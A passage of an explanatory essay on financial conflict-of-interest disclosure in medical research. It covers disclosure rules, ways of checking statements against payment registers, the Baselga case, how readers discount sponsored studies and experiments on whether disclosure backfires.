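> The Alder Heart Foundation paid $900,000 for this trial. Northmoor, which makes the new pill, gave the foundation $850,000 of that money to fund the trial. Northmoor also supplied both pills for free and lent us a statistician. Northmoor chose the comparison drug and its dose, and we chose the outcomes. The university holds the data, and Dr Shah and Dr Reid have full and continuing access. Northmoor's statistician ran the main analysis, which Dr Reid repeated independently. Northmoor had 30 days to comment on the manuscript but could not change it or prevent publication. Northmoor paid Dr Shah $4,000 for lectures last year. Dr Reid's husband owns $20,000 of Northmoor's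 shares.

The bare acknowledgement is true, but a reader would probably assume from it that a charity funded the trial. A critic who read the full statement would know to check the dose of the older pill, because too low a dose would make the new one look better. The critic could also worry less about suppressed results, since the authors held the data and were free to publish.

None of the four rules would require everything in the statement. ICMJE expects authors to describe Northmoor's role, and they would also have to report the free pills, the statistician and the lecture fee. But its form has no question about the husband's shares or the source of the foundation's money. If the Public Health Service rule covered both researchers, Dr Reid would have to declare the shares to the university, but Dr Shah's $4,000 fee would fall below the threshold. The fee would appear in Open Payments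 if Dr Shah were a US doctor.

### Who decides what is relevant

Before 2011, researchers under the Public Health Service rule had to report only interests that would reasonably appear to be affected by their research. That left much of the judgement to the person with the conflict. Researchers must now report significant interests related to any part of their job, and the institution decides whether an interest could directly and significantly affect the research. At MIT, an official first checks whether the interest is related to the research, a committee then recommends what to do, and the vice president for research makes the final decision. These people are less conflicted than the researcher, though they work for an institution that presumably wants the grant.

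ICMJE has also tried to take this judgement away from authors. *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals*, its 2020 editorial, said that many disputes arose because authors and readers disagreed about which ties were relevant. It proposed that authors fill in a checklist of relationships and leave readers to decide which ones mattered.

The draft still limited the list to "topically related" ties. One person objected in the public comments collected by ICMJE (2020) that authors would have to decide for themselves what counted as related, which brought back the same problem. A committee of the German Medical Association's drug commission added that a company's payment for an unrelated project can make the recipient feel obliged to the company. The final form largely addresses the committee's concern. It requires authors to report ties to any organisation whose interests the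 article might affect, so an author writing about high blood pressure should list ties to any maker of drugs for it, even if the article does not mention that maker's products.

The strongest reason for a broad rule is that nobody can question a tie they never hear about. Conflicted authors may sincerely believe that a consulting fee did not affect them, and a narrow rule would then let them leave it out. UKRI's guidance has some of this weakness. UKRI decides whether a declared interest is a conflict. But assessors have to declare a close collaboration with an applicant only if it makes them uncomfortable or unable to be unbiased, so an assessor who is overconfident about their own impartiality would not declare it.

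Broad rules have drawbacks, however. Ten authors with a dozen ties each would produce 120 entries, and the only one that matters might be one author's shares in the sponsor. Another person who commented on the ICMJE draft (2020) feared that such a long form would reduce transparency, and suggested putting the most serious kinds of tie first. Long lists can also reveal a relative's finances, or the author's religious and political commitments, to anyone who reads the article. ICMJE's editors noted that some authors worry that readers will see any entry, even a public grant, as a sign of wrongdoing.

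A rule-maker can avoid much of this by collecting more than it publishes. Authors would give the journal or their employer a full list in confidence, and someone with no stake in the study would choose what to print. Any tie to the sponsor or a direct competitor would appear first, with its amount, however small. A relative's holding could appear as "a close relative of one author owns shares in the sponsor", which tells readers what they need to know without naming anyone. But readers must then trust whoever made the selection, so the rule should state the criteria and let an editor or auditor inspect the full list if somebody challenges what was selected.

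## Checking whether a disclosure is complete

A checker can't tell from the words "nothing to disclose" alone whether they are true. The checker has to compare them with records made by someone other than the author, and then give the author a chance to explain any difference.

### The checking procedure

A checker should start by comparing the statement with the rule in force when the author submitted the paper. If that rule did not cover a payment, the disclosure is complete without it, even if readers would have liked to know about it. *Assessing concordance of financial conflicts of interest disclosures with payments' databases* (El-Rayess, Khamis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 27 studies that had tested disclosures against other records. Twelve of the studies looked for payments in a period counted back from the date of publication, and only one counted back from the date of submission.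 Counting from publication could make an author look dishonest for not disclosing a payment that a company made after the paper was submitted.

A reader can next compare the disclosure with those in earlier versions of the same work, such as a preprint or a conference abstract. *Discordant financial conflicts of interest disclosures* (Weiss and Davis, 2019) compared disclosures for talks at a 2017 cancer meeting with those in the articles that followed. If a tie appears in the abstract but not in the article, it may no longer fall within the reporting period, or the author may have omitted it.

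Comparing the disclosure with those in the author's other papers can also help, particularly papers from about the same time on similar products. Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues used this method in *Consistency of Financial Interest Disclosures in the Biomedical Literature* (2008) to check 2,985 authors of 746 articles about coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. The method works in any field and takes only time, but it won't reveal a tie that the author always omits. Co-authors' statements can help find such omissions. If most of a trial's authors report ties to the sponsor, one who reports none deserves a closer look.

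The checker can then search public records, all of which have large gaps.

| Record | What it can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment register, such as Open Payments | Dates and amounts of company payments to US doctors | Most scientists who are not clinicians; most foreign doctors; payments from companies with no approved product |
| Tax filings of US nonprofits | Pay of senior staff; grants the nonprofit made | Staff members' outside fees; usually the names of donors |
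| Public funders' grant databases | Government grants to a researcher or university | Company contracts; free equipment |
| Company filings and websites | Directors' pay, large shareholders, members of advisory boards | Most consultants' fees; the investors in a fund that owns shares |
| Patent databases | Inventions that name the researcher | Who receives the royalties |

An ordinary web search can fill some of these gaps. *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate* used web searches to check 44 reviews of a drug for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. For eight of them, the searches found information that contradicted the authors' declarations of no conflicts.

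Indirect ties are the hardest to find. Suppose a researcher has invested in a fund that owns a fifth of a small drug company. The company's records will list the fund but not the researcher. Or suppose a drug company makes a general gift to a medical society, which later awards the researcher a grant. The society's tax filing may show the grant but not the gift, and the payment register may show nothing under the researcher's name.

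None of these records shows what the sponsor was allowed to do, so the checker should also ask for the contract terms. A sponsor may refuse to release a whole contract because it contains prices or trade secrets, but it has less reason to withhold the clauses on who holds the data, who runs the analysis and who can delay publication.

Finally, the checker should ask the author about the specific discrepancies. The register may be wrong, the payment may have gone to someone with the same name, or the journal may have lost the disclosure. For *Disclosure of Financial Conflicts of Interests in Interventions*, Eisner, Humphreys and colleagues (2015) asked editors about 92 articles with apparently faulty statements. In 16 cases, the journal had mishandled a disclosure that the authors had submitted.

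### The Baselga case

In September 2018, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and *The New York Times* published the results of such a check on José Baselga, a leading breast cancer researcher and then the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. ProPublica reported that he had listed no industry ties in more than 100 papers since 2013, about 60% of his output. The share without disclosures rose every year and reached 87% in 2017.

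One of these papers was a 2015 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about a trial of the cancer drug Zelboraf. Roche made the drug and sponsored the trial. Baselga declared that he had nothing to disclose, while 14 of his co-authors reported ties to Roche.

Open Payments showed that nine companies had paid him nearly $3.5 million between August 2013 and the end of 2017. Roche paid more than $3 million of this in 2014 and 2015 for his stake in Seragon, a cancer research company it had bought. Roche had also paid him more than $50,000 in consulting fees. In June 2018, he called the results for another Roche drug "incredibly exciting" without mentioning any of these payments, and Roche dropped the drug the same day.

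The reporters needed other records for the rest. Corporate filings showed that Varian, which makes radiation equipment, gave Baselga $260,000 in cash and shares in 2017 for sitting on its board. The hospital's tax filings showed that it had paid him more than $1.5 million in 2016, but not what he earned elsewhere. Baselga had mentioned interests in biotech start-ups in other settings, but the reporters could not establish their total value because companies without an approved product did not have to report to Open Payments and he declined to give the figures.

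Baselga said the lapses were unintentional and agreed to correct 17 articles. He argued that another 62 needed no disclosure because they described conceptual or laboratory work, and that most of the rest had no clinical or financial implications. This defence is weak because companies use early research to decide which products to pursue. In about two-thirds of the papers that omitted his ties, at least one co-author had disclosed their own.

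The hospital said Baselga had properly told it about his outside work, so it already had information that journals and readers lacked. He resigned on 13 September, according to Yeager's *Top Breast Cancer Researcher Didn’t Disclose Financial Ties*. Thomas and Ornstein (2020) later found in tax filings that the hospital had paid him more than $1.5 million in severance. The hospital also overhauled its conflict-of-interest policies.

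### How often disclosures fail

Incomplete disclosures are common, though few researchers have as much to disclose as Baselga. In *The Effect of Financial Conflict of Interest, Disclosure Status, and Relevance*, Cherla, Viso and colleagues (2019) collected about 590 medical and surgical research articles accepted between 2013 and 2016. Each article named a product in its title or abstract and had at least one author whom Open Payments could cover. They compared the authors' statements with the payments companies reported for the year before acceptance, excluding meals and travel worth less than $5,000.

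In 69% of the 511 articles for which disclosure statements were found, the authors' account disagreed with the companies' account. This includes 58% in which the authors had left out at least one tie that was in the register, and 11% in which they had only disclosed a tie that was not in the register. The two accounts listed the same ties in only 4% of articles, and neither listed any in the remaining 27%.

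In a smaller but most worrying group, 94 of the 511 articles (18%), the authors disclosed nothing although the register showed a tie to the product's maker or a competitor. However, clinicians who did not know about the ties gave favourable ratings most often to articles with fully disclosed ties (87% of the time), followed by articles with omissions (73%) and articles with no ties (62%). Only 20 articles had fully disclosed ties.

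The broadest estimates come from *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 40 studies, 38 of them from the United States. Most of the studies used Open Payments. In the pooled results, 66% of authors with payments on record had a discrepancy, usually at least one undisclosed payment (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), as did 81% of articles (72% to 89%).

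Articles have a higher rate of incomplete disclosure than authors partly because one author's omission makes the whole article's disclosure incomplete. If an article has six authors who received payments, and each independently has a 25% chance of omitting one, the chance of at least one omission is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. The rate is much lower when measured in money. Authors failed to disclose 33% of the total value of payments (12% to 58%), because the payments they left out tended to be small. All these figures are averages, and results varied widely across studies, with the rate for authors ranging from 8% to 99%.

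Much of this variation depends on whether a study counts every payment or only those related to the article. El-Rayess and colleagues cite a study of a sports medicine journal in which the rate of discrepancies fell from 83% to 25% when only relevant payments counted. In a study of plastic surgeons, the rate fell from 64% to 20%. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* counted only relevant payments to authors of research on bowel disease. Of the 116 authors who had received any, 77% disclosed all of them, 10% some and 13% none.

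The rate of nondisclosure also depends on whether it is calculated across all authors or only those with something to disclose. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* examined 683 authors at an American surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024, and found that 12% had a significant undisclosed tie. But only 165 of the 683 had a significant tie to disclose, and 82 of those 165 disclosed nothing.

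### Forgetting, relevance and concealment

A mismatch with a register does not show why an author left something out. Taheri and colleagues found only one study that had examined the reasons. It surveyed 91 doctors whose disclosures at a medical meeting were incomplete, and 36 replied. Fourteen said the payment had nothing to do with their presentation, and five had misunderstood the rules. Four said they had disclosed the payment but it was missing from the meeting's programme, and three blamed a co-author who had handled the form. Only two said they had omitted it by accident.

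None of the listed explanations was concealment, but most of the doctors did not reply, and any who had hidden a payment were unlikely to say so. El-Rayess and colleagues looked for evidence of how much underreporting comes from deception and how much from unclear instructions, but found none.

Differing views of what is relevant probably explain many omissions, but authors are poor judges of relevance. Taheri and colleagues report that in the nine studies that assessed relevance, a median of 45% of undisclosed payments (range 6% to 99%) were directly or indirectly related to the work. In five of the six studies that looked at payment size, authors were more likely to omit smaller sums. This fits forgetting, or a belief that the money was trivial, better than it fits concealment, since someone hiding a conflict would have most reason to omit the large payments.

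The pattern across an author's papers can help explain why a payment was left out. An author who lists a consulting fee in March and omits it in April has probably been careless. Carelessness is less plausible if the author discloses the fee in papers on unrelated subjects but never in papers about the paying company's drug, or if the payment was as large as $3 million. Even then, the author may believe that the rules did not require disclosure, so a checker who has only public records should report the omission without claiming to know the motive.

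### What journals and employers do about omissions

Most journals rely on authors' honesty. *Requirements of Clinical Journals for Authors’ Disclosure* (Shawwa, Kallas and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the policies of leading clinical journals. El-Rayess and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 17% had procedures for verifying disclosures, and add that journals often used these procedures only after a reviewer or reader had raised a concern. The editor of *JAMA Internal Medicine* told ProPublica that the journal lacked the resources to check routinely.

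Journals are more likely to act on an incomplete disclosure when somebody else does the checking. Eisner and colleagues studied 134 articles on four widely sold parenting and family programmes, each article with the programme's developer among its authors. They judged the disclosures missing, incomplete or partly misleading in 92 articles, and wrote to the editors as ordinary readers. The editors published corrections for 65 of these. The most common reason for not publishing one, in 16 cases, was that the journal had no disclosure policy when the article appeared. A casual complaint might be less successful, because these researchers described each developer's financial interest, asked for a correction and sent reminders.

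Retraction is much rarer and usually involves other problems as well. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* identified 748 retracted articles for which conflicts of interest were among the stated reasons. They were the only stated reason in 32 cases (4.3%), while concerns about peer review were a factor in 429. The median time from publication to retraction was 948 days, more than two and a half years.

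Journals may rarely enforce bans. The American Association for Cancer Research warned authors on its disclosure forms that it could bar them from its journals for three years if they hid financial ties. It told ProPublica that it had never barred anyone, and that only egregious and consistent violations would make a ban necessary. Baselga, a former president of the association, was one of the two editors in chief of its journal *Cancer Discovery* and had also failed to disclose payments in his own articles there.

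Employers can impose stronger penalties, including dismissal, but they often keep disciplinary decisions confidential, so it is hard to know how often they do. ICMJE's definition of misconduct covers only purposeful omissions, and an author's claim of a misunderstanding is difficult to disprove. Taheri and colleagues want authors who fail to disclose industry ties to expect misconduct charges and academic sanctions. That seems fair for large, repeated omissions after a clear warning, but harsh for an author who forgot to report a company-paid lunch.

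### What a register adds to self-report

A register does not depend on what the author remembers or considers relevant, and it usually gives amounts and dates. Without Open Payments, the reporters could have shown that Baselga's statements were inconsistent, but would have struggled to show how much Roche had paid him.

Registers also have errors and gaps. In seven studies that El-Rayess and colleagues reviewed, between 23% and 85% of the ties that authors had disclosed were missing from the companies' records. Some of these ties probably fell outside the register's scope or period, and others were missing because companies made mistakes. The gaps are wider in countries where reporting is voluntary. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* notes that drug industry associations run most national registers, and that many let doctors opt out. In the United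 Kingdom, only an estimated 55% of payments appear under the recipient's name. The main exceptions are France, Portugal and the United States, where the law requires registers.

Taheri and colleagues suggest that journals fill in the disclosure form from public registers before the author sees it. The author would then confirm each payment or explain why it was wrong or irrelevant, and someone impartial would check the explanation. This would prevent most forgetting, and the author would no longer make the first decision about relevance. But the form would still need blank lines for ties that no register covers. Baselga's form would have listed the payments from Roche, but he would have had to add his start-up interests himself.

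## How readers use a disclosure

Even a complete disclosure helps only if readers give the study roughly the right weight. Some readers ignore the sponsor, and others dismiss the study because of it. A simple calculation shows that these two mistakes can be about equally large.

### How much to discount a sponsored study

Suppose a new pill has a 50% chance of working better than an old one. An independent study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the new pill is better and a 20% chance if it isn't. For a study sponsored by the pill's maker, the chances are 90% and 50%.

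Suppose there are 200 new pills, and 100 of them are better than the old one. The makers' studies would favour 90 of the better pills and 50 of the others, so a pill with a favourable result would have a 90 in 140 chance of being better, or about 64%. Independent studies would favour 80 of the better pills and 20 of the others, so the chance would be 80%.

| | Independent study | Sponsored study |
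|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable result if the pill is better | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a favourable result if it is not | 20% | 50% |
| Belief after a favourable result, starting from 50% | 80% | 64% |
| Belief after an unfavourable result, starting from 50% | 20% | 17% |

The correct estimate is 64%. A reader who ignores the sponsor ends up at 80%, and one who discards the study stays at 50%.

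An unfavourable result for a pill is slightly more convincing when the pill's maker sponsored the study, because a study biased in favour of the pill would rarely find against it if it worked. Readers therefore need to know which result the sponsor wanted in order to use a disclosure.

Several sponsored studies can outweigh one independent study. A favourable independent result quadruples the odds that the new pill is better, while a favourable sponsored one multiplies them by 1.8. Three favourable sponsored results would multiply the odds by about 5.8, raising the reader's estimate from 50% to 85%. But the results can be multiplied like this only if the studies' errors are unrelated. If the maker gave too low a dose of the old pill in all three, the second and third studies would mostly repeat the first one's mistake.

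Nobody knows the true chances for a particular study, but research on many studies gives a rough guide. In the example, sponsored studies are favourable 1.4 times as often as independent ones. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, pooled earlier reviews of medical research and found the same average ratio for significant results that benefited the sponsor. Cochrane's figure for drug and device studies was 1.27. Part of the gap between sponsored and independent studies probably exists because companies test more promising drugs, and readers have no reason to discount results for that part. If the pill already had a 60% chance of being better when its maker tested it, a favourable result would raise the chance to 73%.

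The calculation also applies to readers who don't know who paid. If half of all studies are sponsored, a favourable result from an unknown funder should leave them 71% confident. Learning that the maker paid would lower this to 64%, and learning that the study was independent would raise it to 80%. Readers who already suspect a sponsor should change their confidence less when a disclosure confirms it. Such suspicion is common. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 70% of American adults surveyed expected scientists not to publish a finding that ran counter to the interests of the organisation running the study.

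All of this assumes that disclosing a tie does not itself change how researchers behave. Experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore give some reason to doubt that assumption.

### Experiments in which readers marked studies down

In *Does declaration of competing interests affect readers' perceptions?* (2002), Chaudhry, Schroter and colleagues sent 300 randomly chosen *BMJ* readers one of two versions of a short report on how pain from shingles affects daily life. In one version, the authors worked for a fictitious company and might own stock options in it. In the other, the same authors worked at an ambulatory care centre and had no competing interests. Among the 170 readers who replied, those who saw the company version rated the report as significantly less interesting, important, relevant, valid and believable.

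The lower ratings for validity and believability make sense, but it is less clear why the authors' employer should make shingles pain less relevant to a doctor. Richard Smith, then editor of the *BMJ* and a co-author of the study, later said that the lower ratings on every measure had made him worry that disclosure might be counterproductive (Smith 2012, *Disclosure of conflicts of interest may increase bias*).

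In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested whether doctors discount good trials as well as poor ones. They approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each read abstracts of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and dropout. Each abstract named a large drug company as the funder, named the NIH, or did not mention funding.

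The doctors recognised the differences in rigour, but they trusted industry-funded trials less at every level of rigour. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug tested in an industry-funded trial than one tested in a trial with no stated funder, and half as inclined to prescribe it as one tested in an NIH trial. These figures appear to describe odds, so the differences in probability would be smaller. For example, a fall in probability from 60% to 50% reduces the odds by a third.

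The larger penalty in the comparison with NIH trials fits the calculation above, since doctors who saw no funder may have suspected a company. A company's name reduced doctors' likelihood of prescribing a drug almost as much as a drop from medium to low rigour in the trial, which made them 36% less likely to prescribe it by the same measure.

In autumn 2023, Barrios and colleagues ran a broader survey experiment with two groups of economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Participants read short descriptions of research findings, rated how much they believed them, then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. On average, trust in the economics findings fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary academic economists and 25% among economists in leading research networks. For two findings from the natural sciences, trust fell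 by 42% to 44% in all three groups.

The amount of money affected these readers' trust much less than a company's control over the work did, and a bare funding line leaves out that control. For a study of a financial trading strategy, trust fell by 37% if the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee from a company that used such strategies, and by 44% if the fee was $1 million. For a study of a payment platform that relied on a credit card company's data, trust fell by 52% if the company could review the paper before its release, but rose by 12% if the company had given up that right.

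Readers responded less consistently to the direction of the result. When a study of ride-sharing used a company's private data, trust fell by 27% if the finding favoured the industry and by 13% if it did not. If readers had adjusted only for bias towards the industry, an unfavourable finding should have gained trust. They may also have trusted it less because outsiders could not check the data. Economists trusted an author slightly more for contradicting a position the author had taken in an earlier book, but the public's trust fell by 19% whether or not the new finding agreed with the book.

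Barrios and colleagues also estimated how much less a conflicted paper was worth than an otherwise identical one without a conflict. In their model, this discount is the proportional difference between what readers believe after a conflicted study and after an unconflicted one. It averaged 39%, and is larger than the fall in trust because readers had already allowed for some chance of a conflict before they learned of one. In the pill example, this discount would lower the reader's confidence from 80% to 49%, so a favourable result would leave the reader no more confident than before the study.

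Taken at face value, the percentages would show an overreaction, but they are too rough to establish one. Participants chose from verbal answers, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall. Comparisons between ties are more reliable than the estimated fall in trust for any one tie. Response rates among economists were also low, at 18% for the leading group and 8% for the others.

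### Experiments in which disclosure made little difference

For *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took 75 real abstracts of industry-funded drug trials with favourable conclusions, removed details that could identify the drugs, and translated them into French. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract without being told what the study was testing. A third of the doctors saw no information about funding, a third saw the company's name below the conclusions, and a third saw both the company's name and which authors worked for it or had other financial ties to it.

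The doctors' average confidence in the conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3.6 with no disclosure, 3.8 with the funder's name and 3.2 with the funder and the authors' ties. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a big effect. The 95% confidence interval for the fullest disclosure ran from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.4, and a fall of 1.3 would be more than a third of the score with no disclosure. Confidence was low even without a disclosure, perhaps because the treatment was identified only as "experimental treatment A".

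John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a much larger test during regular peer review at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts submitted between 2014 and 2018. For each manuscript, software sent the authors' disclosures to some reviewers and withheld them from others. The main analysis compared the two groups' scores on the 888 manuscripts that had at least one reviewer from each group.

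Reviewers rated how desirable each manuscript was for publication, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.74 with the disclosures and 2.70 without them. When authors had reported a conflict, reviewers who knew about it gave an average of 2.96, and those who did not gave 2.85 (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.05 to 0.26). This is good evidence against even a small average penalty for disclosing a conflict. The journal's editors had previously indicated that a difference of about 0.4 would change their decision on a manuscript.

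Of the reviewers who received disclosures and answered a follow-up survey, 78% remembered seeing them. Reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But the scores they said they would have given with the opposite information were almost identical to their real scores.

Citations are another measure of what experts do when nobody is asking them about funding. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, studied more than 17,000 articles published in seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Articles with a disclosed conflict received over two and a half times as many citations as those without. The disclosure itself may not explain the difference, because companies tend to work with prominent researchers and may pay for important studies.

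Leuz and colleagues studied authors who first disclosed a conflict of interest after many journals tightened their rules in about 2001, and counted citations to articles the same authors had published earlier without a disclosure. Citations to these earlier articles fell by up to 7% compared with articles by similar authors who disclosed nothing. The quality of the earlier articles had not changed, so other researchers had probably become more wary of their authors. The loss was greater for review articles, where authors have more room for judgement, and for less well-known researchers. A missing citation is only an indirect sign of disbelief, and a critic may cite an article to attack it.

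### Why the results differ

People may respond more strongly when they know that a study is about funding. The doctors in the Kesselheim experiment and the participants in the Barrios survey knew this, and both groups saw several examples in a row. John and colleagues suspect that doctors in such experiments know they are supposed to distrust industry. They mention an earlier experiment that gave each doctor only one abstract and found that information about conflicts of interest had no effect on credibility. But awareness can't explain everything, because Chaudhry's readers also saw only one version and still marked it down.

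The disclosures also described very different ties. In Chaudhry's study, the disclosure described authors who worked for the company and might have owned its stock options. In John's trial, only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a reported conflict listed commercial funding, while 140 listed government funding. Reviewers who saw these disclosures mostly disagreed that the authors had significant conflicts, so they may have seen little to correct for. Scores for the commercially funded manuscripts didn't fall either, but this group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

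Placement probably matters too. In the Barrios survey, participants read the disclosure by itself and answered a question about it immediately. John's reviewers received it in a separate email, up to a day after the manuscript, and nobody told them how to use it. John and colleagues suggest that editors could ask a skilled methodologist or an extra reviewer to examine manuscripts with serious conflicts. The disclosure would then lead to a specific request to check the work, which is easier to follow than a vague duty to allow for bias.

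Experts may also respond less because they can judge more of the work for themselves. John's reviewers had whole manuscripts, while the doctors in the other experiments had abstracts or a short report. However, if the reviewers had spotted bias in the conflicted manuscripts, they should have scored them lower than the others even without the disclosures, but they scored them higher.

A less flattering explanation is that experts excuse ties that are common in their own field. In the Barrios survey, a $1 million consulting fee for the trading study's author reduced trust by 15% among financial economists and 36% among specialists in competition between firms. But when the author of a study of supermarket mergers had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company, trust fell by 39% among the financial economists and 23% among the competition specialists. Greater knowledge of finance cannot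 explain both results. An editor who wants a sceptical reading of a conflicted paper might therefore include a reviewer from a neighbouring field.

### Should readers judge the work on its merits?

Some scientists think readers should not discount research at all because of its funding. Kenneth Rothman, editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, made the best-known attack on disclosure policies in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science* (Rothman, 1993). The title compares these policies to the hunt for communists in the United States in the 1950s, when people could lose their jobs because of their associations. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Tainted Science?*, Rothman argues that the science counts, not who did it or funded it. According to ScienceWriters, editors who shared this view also thought that disclosure could not uncover real misconduct and undermined the research.

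Pointing out that a drug's maker paid for a trial does not identify a flaw in the trial, and a reader who dismisses it for that reason may miss a useful drug. Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that doctors had discounted even large, well-designed trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that they thought rigour should be one of the main factors in a trial's credibility. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor in chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, similarly argued that decisions should rest on the quality of the information in the full study report.

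Readers rarely see everything they would need to judge a trial. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on an NEJM blog, argued that even a full article cannot describe every choice made in a trial. A large, randomised and blinded trial can look excellent even if the sponsoring company has left out side effects or never published its unfavourable trials.

A reader who could examine the original plan, all the data and every unpublished trial would learn little more from the sponsor's name. A reader without that material can use the name as a rough guide to what might be missing. Rothman's argument is therefore strongest for work that others can check fully, such as a mathematical proof or an analysis of public data, and weakest for a trial whose sponsor holds the data.

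Readers should discount a sponsored result less when they can see safeguards against the sponsor's influence. Suppose the maker of the pill had registered its trial in advance, the university held the data, and the maker could not block publication. If these safeguards cut the chance of a favourable result for an ineffective pill from 50% to 25%, and the chance for an effective pill stayed at 90%, a favourable result would raise a reader's belief that the pill works to 78% instead of 64%.

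Readers should avoid counting the same problem twice. Someone who already trusts a trial less because it compared the new drug with too low a dose of an older one should discount it less for its sponsorship.

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a health policy blog post, accepts that discounting a study because of its funding can be rational, but warns that nobody knows exactly how much to discount it. It adds that examples of companies hiding data do not show that other funders' studies are free of bias. Barrios and colleagues cite research in which papers by authors affiliated with central banks found larger benefits from quantitative easing, a policy that central banks carry out. Readers therefore have reason to ask what a public funder hoped to find, too.

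## Whether disclosure changes the conduct of researchers and sponsors

Readers don't correct reliably for a sponsor's influence, so disclosure would protect research better if it also changed what researchers and sponsors do. The evidence suggests that disclosure can deter people from accepting ties they are free to refuse, but may make matters worse when they can't avoid them.

### Why silence should give a conflict away

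In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers should reveal unfavourable information even when no rule requires it. The same reasoning applies to authors.

Suppose five authors have received $0, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 from the maker of the drug they studied. Readers know these five amounts but not who received which, and the more money they think an author took, the less they trust that author. If nobody discloses, readers assume each author received the average, $20,000. The authors who received nothing and $10,000 therefore gain by disclosing. The average for the three who are still silent is now $30,000, so the author with $20,000 is better off disclosing. That raises the average for the remaining two to $35,000, so the author with $30,000 discloses too. Readers can then work out that the last silent author received $40,000.

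This works only if readers know that a tie is possible and notice when an author doesn't mention one. Suppose half the readers assume that a silent author received nothing. Once the authors who received $0 and $10,000 have disclosed, the attentive readers estimate that the other three received $30,000 each, and the rest still assume they received nothing, so the average estimate is $15,000. The author who received $20,000 now looks better by staying silent, as do the two who received more.

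Real audiences often fail to see what missing information implies. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) cites research showing that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers do not guess why there are no reviews. Readers of research have even less to go on, since they may not know that a company lends data to academics in the field, and a missing disclosure statement may only mean that the journal didn't ask for one.

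The argument also assumes that authors can't lie. In the example, the author with $40,000 could write "nothing to disclose". Few journals check such statements, so a dishonest author runs little risk, and the same words from an honest author become less convincing. A mandatory rule helps by making a missing statement easy to notice and a false one punishable. But having to disclose a conflict can also change how people behave once they have one.

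### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes in full. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds each, from about three feet away, and guessed how much money each held. The actual values ranged from $10.01 to $27.06. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator.

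An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if the error exceeded $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they earned the most when their estimator was accurate. The others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. In about half of these conflicted cases, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

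| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
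| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised advisers' average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators' guesses moved only $2.47 further from the advice and rose by $1.33, but neither change was statistically significant. Their errors did grow significantly. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

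The jars were a flawed test because students tended to underestimate their value. Even advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48 on average, but the jars were worth $18.16 on average. Inflated advice could therefore be closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could be further from it. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were less accurate.

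Cain and his co-authors ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four local houses. They were more accurate at this than participants in the coin experiment had been at their task. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly after a warning, which tended to improve their estimates. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected pay in much the same way as in the coin experiment.

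### Why the advice got worse

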